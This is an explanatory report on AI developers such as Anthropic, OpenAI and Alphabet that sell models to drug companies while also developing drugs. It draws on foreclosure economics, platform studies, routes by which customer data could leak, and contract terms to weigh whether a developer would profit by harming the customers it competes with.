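# AI developers as suppliers and competitors in drug development and other regulated industries

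## How did AI developers come to compete with the drug companies that buy their models?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell those models to drug companies. Some now also develop drugs, in their own laboratories or through sister companies. A drug company may therefore be planning its research with a tool from a firm that also does drug research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that the people using Claude to discover and develop drugs are "our customers, our biotechnology partners, and our own researchers", as quoted in pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026).

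Economists call the market for an input, here AI models, upstream, and the market where firms use that input, here drugs, downstream. A company that operates in both is vertically integrated, which is common and often harmless. Many breweries, for example, own pubs. The arrangement is more awkward when the company has a dual role, meaning that it also sells the input to its downstream competitors. A brewery that owns pubs has a dual role only if it also supplies competing pubs.

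A supplier that competes with its customers has a reason to hurt them that an ordinary supplier lacks. It can make them less competitive by refusing to sell them the model, or by offering worse terms or lower quality, which competition lawyers call foreclosure. Self-preferencing is a wider term for treating one's own downstream business better than the rivals one supplies. A developer that gave its own chemists a new model three months before customers got it would be self-preferencing, even if no customer lost a drug as a result. The supplier may also learn from a drug company's requests to the model which proteins the company is working on and which experiments failed. A firewall is the set of rules and technical barriers that keeps such information away from the supplier's competing business.

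### From target to approval

How much this matters depends on the stage of drug development at which the model is used. OpenAI gives an estimate of roughly 10 to 15 years on average for a drug to go from target discovery to regulatory approval in the United States. The consultancy Deloitte put the average cost across 20 large companies at $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, up from $2.23 billion the year before, according to 刘 (2026), *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

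Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein involved in the disease that a drug might act on. Scientists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then alter it repeatedly until it binds tightly, lasts long enough in the body and does no obvious harm. They test the best candidates in cells and animals, which is called preclinical testing. If the results are good enough, the company asks the regulator for permission to test the drug in people. Phase 1 trials are small and mainly test safety and dose. Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. The regulator then reviews the evidence, including the company's manufacturing plans.

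AI first became well known for work near the start of this sequence. AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shapes of proteins, and its makers won a Nobel Prize for it. General-purpose models have since spread to much later stages. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) named six organisations that the company had worked with for several months. 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* gives the fullest account of what each organisation did.

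The first stage in that account is choosing a target. The Column Group, an investment firm, is setting up a drug company, Pleiades, whose staff have used Claude to assess 45 target-disease pairings. Molecule design comes next. Divergence Labs, which works on food allergy, had Claude generate about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month with little human help. In early screening, 20 of them pulled IgE, the antibody behind allergic reactions, off immune cells, and three outperformed the standard drug. BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 variants of its molecules in ten weeks, and the best bound its target more than ten times as strongly as before. At Generate Biomedicines, six scientists used Claude to redesign a stretch of genetic instructions for CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that re-engineers a patient's immune cells. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version,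 and the cells made about ten times as many tumour-recognising receptors.

The other two partners used Claude for work that has little to do with molecules. Enveda's manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their time on documents. In a test on 1,061 pages of manufacturing records, Claude flagged all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven more possible ones. The reviewers' time fell from over 25 hours to under three. Bristol Myers Squibb, the largest of the six, uses Claude to analyse its own unpublished data, compare plans for early clinical trials and estimate their chances of success.

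These numbers come from Anthropic and companies that chose to work with it, and nearly all of them describe work done before any test in people. 刘 cautions that tighter binding or more receptors is still some distance from a drug that helps patients. The Enveda test covered only one set of documents, but it is easier to accept as it stands because the chemists could check Claude against the human reviewers' 11 findings, and because hours of paperwork are what the company wanted to cut.

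The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports an estimate that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, gave at an Anthropic event in June 2026. He said that AI could cut the time a drug candidate takes to reach approval from about twelve years to seven or eight. The saving would come from delays in information and operations, which make up roughly 40% of the time, while animal tests and human trials would hardly get shorter. Removing all of those delays would leave 7.2 years, so the forecast holds only if AI removes nearly all of them. Narasimhan also thinks that the success rate could double from 8% to 16%, but that the hardest part is still picking a target that matters to the disease. Anthropic's Kauderer-Abrams was more cautious when Tech Brew (2025) interviewed him in November 2025. The first wave of AI-designed drugs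 was then entering early trials, and he thought it was too early to judge the result.

### Anthropic's year

*Claude for Life Sciences*, which announced Anthropic's first product line for the field in October 2025, said the company was focused on "building the tools to allow researchers to make new discoveries" and hoped that AI models would eventually make such discoveries autonomously. It also set the goal of having Claude support the entire process through to commercialisation. Anthropic therefore aimed from the start to cover everything a drug company does, although it did not yet own any of the drugs.

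The purchases began in April 2026 with Coefficient Bio, a biotech start-up that had been operating out of public view. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, gives the price as $400 million in stock, a figure from the news site The Information. In June Anthropic launched Claude Science, a workbench that connects scientific databases, analysis tools and specialised AI agents. At the launch event it also announced its own preclinical drug programmes targeting neglected diseases, which conventional drug companies consider unprofitable. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said that this fitted its mission and that first-hand experience would improve the tools it sells.

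If Anthropic works only on neglected diseases that its customers do not want to pursue, it is hardly their competitor, but it is unclear how firm that choice is. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* reports that executives told the health news site STAT that the company *may* focus on such therapies, an intention it can revise. EMARKETER's analysts raised the possibility that Anthropic would become a threat to drugmakers, but thought it far too early for sweeping conclusions.

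In July Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, but it did not disclose the deal until 27 October. Mithril's only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) reports that before the acquisition he decided on the research and judged the results, 11 outside laboratories did the experiments, and Claude handled much of the rest, including contracts, project tracking and draft emails. The venture firm Atlas Venture invested in Mithril, and part-time advisers helped with the science. Anthropic has not published the price. Tranbarger now works at Anthropic and plans to start several more projects.

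Mithril's two programmes, which are among Anthropic's first, address LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy and a group of disorders called alpha-dystroglycanopathies. These rare inherited diseases break the connection between muscle cells and the tissue around them. Mithril's idea is to reconnect them with an antibody that attaches to the muscle cell at one end and the surrounding tissue at the other. The LAMA2 programme went from idea to mouse experiments in under 18 months. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice and, on some measures, about twice the muscle force. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, as did one mouse on the highest dose.

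These results are encouraging but very early. If the treated group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a survival difference at least this favourable about one time in seven, so the strength results are better evidence than the survival figures. Anthropic expects that, if further work goes well, one candidate could be ready for human trials in late 2028 at the earliest. Any approval would come years later.

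Meanwhile, Anthropic was expanding its own scientific research. In August, its *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that Claude could design protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, at least as well as leading human experts. In September, the company announced a biology laboratory and the discovery, made with Claude's help, of an enzyme system that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) noted that some scientists considered that finding overblown. The laboratory matters more here than the enzyme because it lets Anthropic test molecules without depending on partners for every experiment.

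Drug companies continued to sign up as customers throughout this period. Also in September, the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk adopted Claude Science in pursuit of its goal of becoming "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company", according to Jensen (2026) in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*. The broadest count of customers comes from the prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October. Citing the prospectus, 刘 reports that nine of the world's ten largest drug companies were customers as of 30 September, and that each had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months.

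The count strongly suggests that almost all large drug companies buy from Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of how much they rely on it. Nine customers at the threshold would bring in $900,000 a year in total, while Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The nine companies probably spend well above the threshold, but Anthropic has not disclosed revenue or spending for its life sciences business. The timing is also a reason for some caution, because Anthropic published its partners' results and the Mithril purchase one day after filing to sell shares to the public, when it had a strong incentive to show investors a large new market.

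### Three forms of entry

Anthropic runs its drug programmes inside the company that sells Claude. Alphabet, Google's parent, chose much earlier to develop drugs through a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, which came out of Google DeepMind in 2021. Isomorphic Labs has its own outside investors, although Demis Hassabis runs both it and DeepMind. It has raised far more than Anthropic is known to have spent on drugs. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion funding round on 17 November, with Alphabet again among the investors. Taylor (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*, notes that this was its second multibillion-dollar round in six months.

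Isomorphic designs molecules for drug companies, including Eli Lilly and Novartis, and also has wholly owned programmes in cancer and immunology. Two days after the funding round, it agreed to design small-molecule drugs for Merck against a cancer target. According to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026), Merck provides data sets for Isomorphic's design software and is responsible for testing, manufacturing and selling any resulting drugs. Merck is therefore giving cancer data to a company that is developing its own cancer drugs. The contract may well address this, but the overlap is closer than any at Anthropic, whose work on rare muscle diseases is far from the main business of most large drugmakers.

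Despite its funding, Isomorphic has been slow to reach patients. Its November announcement mentions positive preclinical results and describes clinical trials as still to come. AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026), a news digest and not the strongest source, reports that the company is aiming for first trials by the end of 2026, a year later than its earlier goal. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has spun off a drug design company, as Alphabet did. According to 刘, the spin-off, Anew Labs, has reportedly raised about $290 million at a valuation of around $1.5 billion.

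Running the drug business through a separate company, Isomorphic, changes who shares in the profits and who is responsible for the business, but Alphabet still has an interest in it. Google sells general-purpose models to Isomorphic's competitors, while Google DeepMind has not allowed them to use AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold2, commercially.

OpenAI has so far stayed closest to selling tools. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, chemistry and drug discovery. OpenAI works with Moderna and Novo Nordisk, among others, and Novo Nordisk also buys from Anthropic. On 20 October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio for an undisclosed sum. According to Mills, Orchestra's software lets scientists hand AI agents jobs such as monitoring studies, tracking timelines and spotting likely delays. The purchase gave OpenAI no drug of its own.

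OpenAI could acquire a financial interest in drugs without opening a laboratory. Sam Altman, its chief executive, raised the possibility of royalties or investment in February 2026. If OpenAI took a royalty on one customer's asthma drug, it would earn more whenever that drug outsold another customer's asthma drug, and to the second customer it would look much like a competitor. None of OpenAI's purchases or product launches described here involves such a deal, so this remains only a possibility.

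Isomorphic, Anthropic and OpenAI don't yet compete with their customers for sales, since none of them sells a medicine or has announced a drug in human trials. But drug companies compete for targets, patents, scientists and investors' money long before they sell anything, and Isomorphic is already a rival in this sense to the companies it supplies, in two of the industry's busiest fields. Anthropic is a rival to anyone working on its two groups of muscle diseases, but only a potential rival to the big drugmakers on its customer list as long as it keeps to diseases they have passed over. OpenAI competes with other sellers of software for drug research, but not yet with any drug company.

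Smaller, specialist AI companies have the most immediate reason to worry. They sell drugmakers the same kind of help that Claude and GPT-Rosalind offer, and many also have their own drug candidates, so a frontier developer can compete with them in both markets. An employee of one such company, the Chinese firm XtalPi, told 刘 that the arrival of major players had made competition fiercer. The employee thought the newcomers lacked high-quality unpublished experimental data and the laboratories to make and test molecules, and expected them to work with companies that have both. The newcomers could also buy such a company. Ellis-Taitt reports that Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a frontier AI developer to acquire a whole pharmaceutical company in 2027.

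## When does a supplier gain by harming customers it competes with?

A supplier that harms a competing customer may gain in the customer's market, but it risks losing the customer's payments. Until the 1970s, American courts were suspicious of suppliers that moved into their customers' markets. Then economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago argued that even a monopolist normally gains nothing by shutting its customers out. Much of the later theory of foreclosure is about when this argument, known as the single-monopoly-profit argument, fails.

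### Why a monopolist might leave its customers alone

Farrell and Weiser (2002), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, explain the argument with a games console. They were writing for regulators deciding whether owners of broadband networks must let other companies use them (open access). Suppose that games are worth $100 to each console buyer when many studios compete, but only $70 when the console maker controls all the games, so buyers will pay $30 less for the console. If the maker earns $20 per buyer from its games monopoly, it loses $10 overall, so it lets the studios compete. If it could earn $40, it would take over the games, but would then presumably create more value than it destroyed. By the same logic, drug companies that get good results from a model will pay more for it, so the developer should want them to do well.

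The argument holds only under unusual conditions. Salop's *Invigorating Vertical Merger Enforcement* lists three: the supplier is an unregulated monopolist that no newcomer can challenge, customers use its product in fixed proportions with their other inputs, and the customers' own market is perfectly competitive. None of them holds for AI models used in drug research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another, a drug company can use more AI and fewer chemists (or the reverse), and a patent protects the seller of a new drug from direct copies. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether a developer would profit from harming drug companies.

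The argument is probably weakest for AI because of pricing. The console maker collects its share of the games' value through the price of the console. An AI developer that charges for usage may earn as much from summarising manufacturing records as from an analysis that picks a billion-dollar drug target. To collect a share of the drug's value, it would need something like the royalties that OpenAI has considered. Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, compares giving a biotech company free software for a royalty to offering Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word for a share of his next book. If he is right that drug companies will refuse, owning a drug is the main way left for a developer to profit from a drug's success. Farrell and Weiser describe a similar effect when a regulator caps the price of a platform and the owner seeks the missing profit in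 an adjacent market.

### How a supplier can gain

*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) shows that even a true monopolist can have a reason to favour its own business. When a supplier sells more to a customer's competitors, it reduces the value of what it sold to that customer. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and its price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units on the market. The supplier would do best if 50 units reached the market at $50 each, bringing in $2,500. It could try to sell 25 units to each of two competing firms, charging each firm $1,250. But once the first firm has agreed, the supplier and the second firm can make more between them if the second firm takes 37.5 units instead of 25. The price then falls to $37.50, so the second firm's units are worth about $1,406 and the first firm's are worth less than the $1,250 it paid.

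The first firm expects this and refuses to pay $1,250. Each firm ends up taking about 33 units, and the supplier collects only about $2,222. If the supplier owns one of the two firms and stops supplying the other, it can collect the full $2,500. A drug company is in a similar position to the first firm. It might pay a great deal for a model that none of its competitors has, but not if it expects the developer to sell them the same model next month.

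A supplier can also gain without driving rivals out of the market. Krattenmaker and Salop argue in *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986) that raising rivals' costs is enough. In one of Salop's examples, a large hospital buys an important group of anaesthetists, which then charges smaller hospitals more. Other anaesthetists may also raise their prices, since the smaller hospitals have fewer alternatives. The large hospital can then charge more itself because its competitors' costs are higher.

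Krattenmaker and Salop propose a two-step test for such cases. The first step is whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs. If it does, the second is whether it lets the company responsible charge more than a competitive price. They expected few complaints to pass both steps. In drug research, the harm could be delay, if a company with a worse model took longer to find a molecule. The second step would then depend on whether the delay let the developer patent something the customer would otherwise have found first.

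A supplier can harm customers it competes with in subtler ways than openly refusing to sell to them. Farrell and Weiser note that an integrated supplier can easily bias the timing of releases, the design of interfaces and the details of pricing. Rey and Tirole add that when customers can turn to an inferior substitute, the supplier will often keep selling them a limited amount, because it would rather have some of their money than lose them to the substitute. Since there are several AI suppliers on the market, a customer is therefore more likely to get a late or slightly worse model than to be refused one.

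Some customers are also potential competitors in the supplier's own market. Netscape's web browser ran on Microsoft's Windows and made Windows more useful, but it could eventually have made the choice of operating system matter less. Microsoft set out to exclude it. Specialist AI companies that build on Claude or GPT and sell software to drugmakers are in a similar position. A frontier developer might want to weaken them even if it had no interest in drugs.

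### What integration can improve

The usual economic defence of vertical integration is that it removes a double margin. In the numerical example above, suppose the supplier sells to just one firm, which is the only seller to the public. The supplier charges $50 a unit. The firm adds its own margin, charges $75 and sells 25 units. The two companies earn $1,875 between them. If they merge, the combined company charges $50, sells 50 units and earns $2,500. Buyers pay less and the owners earn more because the combined company adds only one margin.

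Salop doubts that mergers lower prices by removing a double margin as often as companies claim. Contracts may already have removed it, for example through a fixed fee plus a low price per unit. A merged company that also supplies its competitors has a reason to keep its own price up, because it loses a sale of the input for each customer it takes from them. Any saving must also outweigh the gain from raising rivals' costs.

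A drug company pays for AI while it is researching a drug, and the bill does not grow with the number of pills it later sells, so cheaper AI gives it little reason to cut the price of the pill. Cheaper AI could lead the company to start projects it would otherwise have thought too expensive, which would benefit patients, but AI is a small part of what a drug costs to develop.

In Calcalist's *Anthropic wants to disrupt drug discovery*, Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, defends its drug programmes by saying that building the right models and tools requires living alongside the industry, and that "there is no substitute for your own experience". This is plausible, since a customer may report that a tool failed without explaining why it dropped the whole project, whereas Anthropic's own scientists can tell its engineers everything. Farrell and Weiser also note that an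 integrated supplier has more reason than an independent firm to work hard on such a project, because a success also makes its main product more valuable. But Anthropic was already getting months of feedback from six partner organisations, so the benefit of owning drugs is only what it learns beyond that. Customers benefit only if the improvements reach the version of Claude they can buy.

The case for working on neglected diseases is simpler because patients may get a drug they would otherwise never have had, and no drug company loses business.

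Entering the market also makes customers nervous, even when the supplier has done nothing wrong. Companies have sometimes given up a business to prevent this. Farrell and Weiser suggest that AT&T may have spun off Lucent, its equipment maker, in the 1990s to reassure telephone companies that bought Lucent's equipment while competing with AT&T. Rey and Tirole find that giving up the business pays only if the supplier expects to lose more from departing customers than it could gain by favouring its own business.

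### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A drug company brings an AI developer $30 million a year in profit. Both are working on a drug that will be worth $2 billion to whichever is first and nothing to the other.

Suppose the developer openly refuses to sell the drug company its best model. This raises the developer's chance of being first by two percentage points, which is worth $40 million on average. But there is a 50% risk that the drug company switches to another supplier and the developer loses four years of margin, or $120 million. The expected loss is $60 million, so refusing leaves the developer $20 million worse off on average.

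Now suppose that it keeps selling the model but secretly uses the customer's data. This adds five points, worth $100 million. If there is a 10% risk that the customer finds out and leaves, the expected loss is only $12 million, and the developer comes out $88 million ahead. The result changes if other customers leave as well. With nine customers of the same size, the developer would put $1.08 billion at risk. The expected loss would be $108 million, slightly more than the gain. (Anthropic happens to count nine of the ten largest drug companies as customers.)

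| What the developer does | Expected loss of margin | Net result for a $2 billion drug | Net result for a $50 million drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly refuses its best model | $60m | −$20m | −$59m |
| Secretly uses data; one customer would leave | $12m | +$88m | −$9.5m |
| Secretly uses data; nine customers would leave | $108m | −$8m | −$105.5m |

Small changes in the chance of detection or of customers leaving reverse the results for the $2 billion drug. Refusing to supply the model becomes profitable when the customer's chance of leaving falls below one in three. With nine customers at stake, secret use is profitable if the risk of detection is 9% instead of 10%. The developer also gains $46 million from secret use if the risk stays at 10% but only half of the nine customers can realistically leave.

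For a neglected disease, where the drug is worth $50 million, the supplier loses money by harming the customer in every row. Even in the most favourable case, with one customer and a 10% risk, the supplier would gain only if the drug were worth more than $240 million. This supports the view that Anthropic's choice of diseases protects its customers, provided that the drugs are worth little. Some drugs for rare diseases are very profitable, however. Vertex, for instance, sells billions of dollars' worth of cystic fibrosis drugs a year.

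The Chicago argument also applies to this example. Suppose that losing the best model would lower the customer's chance of being first by three percentage points and raise the developer's by two. The customer would then pay up to $60 million for access, while the developer would gain only $40 million by refusing, so they should be able to agree on a price. But that price would have to reflect this particular race, which a standard usage charge does not.

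The calculation also assumes that the developer weighs gains and losses across the whole company. But the team working on the drug may get the credit for being first while the sales team loses the customers. Farrell and Weiser observe that staff often resist helping an outside firm take business from their own division, even when the company as a whole would benefit. A developer could therefore harm a customer even when doing so hurts the company overall.

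On the other hand, the example may leave out too many customers by counting only nine drug companies. Law firms, banks and software companies also give AI developers confidential material, and they would hear about a betrayal. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, citing figures from The Information, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $50 billion. Losing 1% of that for a year would cost nearly $500 million. A developer with a large business outside drugs has more to lose from getting caught than the example assumes.

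### Can drug companies leave?

A drug company that is unhappy with Claude can go to OpenAI or Google, and some companies, such as Novo Nordisk, already work with more than one supplier. A close substitute protects the customer by making it easier to leave. It also reduces what the developer gains by refusing to supply the customer, who can carry on with a model that is nearly as good.

People in the industry disagree about how close the substitutes are. In pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*, Kauderer-Abrams said that Anthropic's models are consistently the most capable at life sciences reasoning. Ramy Farid, who runs the drug simulation company Schrödinger, said that everybody has access to the AI and that anyone who calls algorithms their competitive advantage is lying. Both men have a commercial interest in their claims. Farid's company makes data that others use to train their models,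 so he benefits if people think data is what matters.

Customers can also reduce their dependence on a competing supplier by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A supplier cannot withdraw a model that is already on the customer's machines or see what the customer does with it. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading models. That gap could matter when two companies are racing to patent the same kind of molecule, even though a drug takes ten years or more to develop.

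Switching suppliers also takes work. Garry Pairaudeau, founder of the AI drug discovery company DaltonTx, told pharmaphorum that models and tools may become interchangeable, but that every company ends up with its own set-up, tuned to its data and expertise. A company can switch fairly easily if its set-up works with any model, but it has to rebuild and retest a set-up that depends on one supplier's product. Anthropic has offered Claude Science to researchers free or at a discount, and a laboratory that comes to run all its other tools through Claude Science will find it harder to switch.

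Rieger, managing editor of the technology outlet BetaKit, puts Anthropic's share of the enterprise market at 41%, without naming a source. According to Farrell and Weiser, American courts often treat a share of 50% to 70% as a first sign of monopoly, so 41% would be too low. But that figure covers businesses of all kinds, and Anthropic's share among drug companies could be higher or lower. Rieger also points out that some of the loudest critics of Anthropic's move into drugs, including Palantir's chief executive Alex Karp, have interests in Anthropic's competitors.

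The same caution applies to Noam Solomon, chief executive of Immunai, which builds a clinical database with data from drug companies. He told Calcalist that there was "no way" drug companies would work with someone whose tools would compete with their drugs. But Novo Nordisk adopted Claude Science after Anthropic had announced its own drug programmes.

Software companies have had longer to respond to AI suppliers that compete with them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic approached the design companies Figma and Canva as partners for Claude Design, then shortly before the launch added features that competed directly with their products. Figma left the partnership. The coding company Cursor has remained a customer, although it competes with Claude Code, which has overtaken it in revenue. Entering customers' markets has not stopped Anthropic's growth, as its annualised revenue grew fivefold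 in five months. However, demand for better models could have hidden the loss of many customers.

A drug company that moves from Claude to Google's models would still have a supplier with drug interests, because Alphabet has a stake in Isomorphic Labs. OpenAI could become a third such supplier, which would leave no neutral one among the leaders. Salop warns that when several suppliers integrate in parallel, each has more reason to treat independent customers badly, since the others may do the same.

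### Evidence from shops, apps and television

The AI developers' drug programmes are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on customers. The nearest evidence comes from online platforms. In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) studied what happened when Amazon began selling products that outside sellers already offered on its site. In June 2013 they collected data on 163,853 products that Amazon did not sell itself. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling 4,852 of them, or 3%.

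Amazon tended to start selling products that already had higher sales and better reviews from other sellers. This is more consistent with wanting to share in those sellers' success than with wanting to fix poor service. Amazon was less likely to enter where sellers had to work harder, which Zhu and Liu measured by how often sellers answered shoppers' questions. Compared with similar products that Amazon did not enter, demand rose and shipping costs fell for those it did, but the affected sellers became less inclined to expand on Amazon. The comparison cannot fully rule out that Amazon picked products that were about to sell well anyway.

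Sellers on a platform may react before its owner starts competing with them. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied Android app developers as the threat of competition from Google grew. The developers innovated less on the threatened apps, raised the prices of those apps and moved their efforts elsewhere. Wen and Zhu note that the new areas may have been less profitable for the developers, but that fewer people may have wasted time making the same app.

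When Google did enter a market, the effect could be different. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* followed 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015 and estimated that the launch made major updates to competing photography apps 9.6% more likely. Leyden's *Sherlocking* (2026) examined 22 times Apple entered an App Store market between 2016 and 2021, using similar apps on Google Play for comparison. An earlier draft, which covered 23 entries, reported that responses varied widely and that many markets showed no meaningful response. A study of one app category is therefore a poor guide to what drug companies will do.

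These studies examine entry rather than unfair treatment. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, looked for favouritism directly by recording search results through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. They found that Amazon's own brands ranked higher than similar products. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sellers get by paying for a sponsored position. It is hard to rule out that the Amazon products were better in ways the researchers could not observe.

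Health insurance offers a case closer to raising rivals' costs. American insurers hire pharmacy benefit managers to negotiate drug prices and run their drug plans, and some of these managers belong to competing insurers. *Disadvantaging Rivals* (Gray, Alpert and Sood, 2023) studied a large 2015 merger between an insurer and a benefit manager. Premiums at rival insurers rose afterwards, as one would expect if the merged company had raised their costs.

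Integration had better results in cable television when regulation required channel owners to supply competing distributors. Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, modeled the American market using data from 2000 to 2010, concentrating on regional sports channels. They simulated a cable company owning such a channel and found that viewers gained on average under this requirement. Without it, some owners had reason to withhold the channel from competitors.

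*Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) uses a theoretical model to examine the effects of banning platforms from selling on the marketplaces they run. In the model, competition from the platform's own product holds down outside sellers' prices. A ban often helps those sellers but leaves consumers or society as a whole worse off, even if the platform copies products and steers shoppers towards its own. Rules against copying and steering give better results than a ban.

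### What carries over to a patent race

Shoppers gained from Amazon's entry because two sellers could offer the same product at once. In a race for a patent, the loser may be unable to sell its molecule, so the price competition in Hagiu, Teh and Wright's model largely disappears. But drug races are rarely winner-take-all. Another company can often develop a different molecule for the same target, as several did with cholesterol drugs, and still take a good share of the market. The worked example, which gives the winner $2 billion and the loser nothing, therefore overstates what a developer would gain by cheating.

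Duplicated effort can also be more useful in drug development than in apps. Ten nearly identical torch apps may be wasteful, but a second drug programme for the same disease improves the chance that patients get a treatment. At the 8% success rate that Narasimhan cited, two independent programmes have about a 15% chance of producing at least one approved drug. The second adds little if both aim at the same target and that target is wrong. Still, if fear of an AI developer's entry led drug companies to abandon promising targets, patients could lose more than app users did.

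Zhu and Liu's finding about effort is more reassuring. Amazon stayed out of many products that needed work from sellers, and few products need more work than a drug, so a developer may prefer to sell tools to companies that already have the laboratories, trial sites and patience. But Amazon makes thousands of small decisions, and sellers can adjust their trust in it over time. A developer might need to harm a customer only once to gain a very valuable drug, and four years of lost margin might not be enough to deter it.

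Detection is also much easier in a shop. A seller can see on the product page that Amazon has become a competitor. A drug company may learn of a rival programme only when a patent application becomes public, usually 18 months after filing. Even then, it would struggle to tell whether the developer had used its data or read the same scientific papers. The studies of shops and apps are therefore a poor guide to the risk of detection, which is 10% in the worked example but could well be lower in reality.

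## What can a model supplier learn from its customers, and what limits its use?

A supplier gains from a customer's data only if it learns something it could not easily find out for itself. In drug research, the name of the protein a customer is targeting may be enough. The customer may have spent years on genetic studies and failed experiments before choosing that target, and a rival that learns of the choice gets much of the benefit without doing that work. Patents do little to prevent this, because a rival can often patent a different molecule for the same target. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down Amgen's claims to a whole class of antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking the protein PCSK9.

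Knowledge of a customer's failures is also commercially valuable. If a drug company spends two years finding out that blocking a certain protein damages the liver, a competitor that hears of it can skip those two years. The timing of requests can be informative as well. A customer that stops asking about one protein and starts planning a trial of a drug against another has shown which target it considers more promising.

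### How the information reaches the supplier

There are at least eight routes.

| Route | What the supplier could learn |
|---|---|
| Prompts and files | The target, the molecule and the results of failed experiments |
| Stored logs | The order of the work, including when the company dropped a target |
| Safety review | The content of requests that an automated system has flagged |
| Usage statistics | Growing interest in a disease across many customers |
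| Engineers working with the customer | How the company chooses projects and where it loses time |
| Research partnerships | Unpublished results, and which tasks the model does badly |
| Data purchases | Whatever the company agrees to sell, possibly including old failures |
| Shared directors | Strategy and spending plans |

A model supplier can learn the most from the prompts and files its customers send. Code names do little to hide which protein a customer is studying, since anyone can usually identify a protein by looking up its amino acid sequence in a public database. AI agents also receive more information than chatbots do. Before Anthropic bought Mithril, the company relied on Claude for most of its office work, so its prompts must have covered much of what it did.

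Usage statistics reveal less about any one company, but the limits on their use are less clear. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* define customer content as what the customer submits and what the model returns, which does not include the number of requests a company makes. The number of requests about obesity is harder to classify, because a person or a program has to read the requests to count them. If that number doubled across nine large drug companies, Anthropic would know that the industry was moving toward obesity drugs without knowing which molecules any company was working on.

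AI developers also send engineers to help customers use their models. The news outlet Semafor notes that these engineers return with a deep understanding of how the customer works, which a suspicious customer might see as reconnaissance. A confidentiality clause covers what they learn, but an engineer who later joins the developer's drug team will still know which of the customer's approaches failed.

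Customers can reveal information about their projects when they complain about a model. A scientist who reports that Claude keeps proposing antibodies that clump together is giving Anthropic feedback on its product, but is also describing a problem with the project. Anthropic's terms let it use feedback about its services without any obligation to the customer.

A company that sells its data can at least decide what to hand over, at what price and on what conditions. The Information's *OpenAI, Anthropic Discuss Data Deals With Biotech and Other Companies* reported talks about such sales.

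### What the contracts promise

A drug company needs a developer to promise both not to train on its data and not to use the data for competing products, because neither promise covers the other. A developer that made only the first promise could still let its own chemists read the company's results. If it made only the second, it could train a model on those results, and the model might suggest the company's drug target to another company even if none of the developer's employees had seen the results.

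Anthropic's standard terms explicitly bar it from training models on customer content. The confidentiality clause also implies that Anthropic may not use that content to run a rival drug programme, because it permits use only to exercise rights and perform obligations under the contract. Anthropic may share the content only with people who need to know it. But the clause does not mention competing products, and it exempts anything Anthropic develops independently. If both companies arrived at the same drug target, the customer would probably have to show that Anthropic had not found it independently.

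The terms are more direct about competition from customers, who may not use Claude to build a competing product or service. The examples are training competing AI models and reselling the service, which suggests that the rule is about AI products. Read literally, it might also cover a drug company that used Claude to design a treatment for one of the two groups of muscle diseases Anthropic is targeting. Adding a sentence on whether the rule extends beyond AI products would settle this.

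OpenAI's *Business Terms* say that it will use customer content only as necessary to provide its services, comply with the law and enforce its policies. They also say that it will not use the content to develop or improve the services. The first promise matters more to a drug company. A drug is not one of OpenAI's services, so the second promise would not prevent OpenAI from using customer content to develop one, but the first would. Google Cloud's *Data governance and generative AI*, which covers a single business product, says that customer data does not train foundation models and refers to a separate data processing addendum for details. Isomorphic is a separate company, so Google would also have to share the data with it before Isomorphic could use it.

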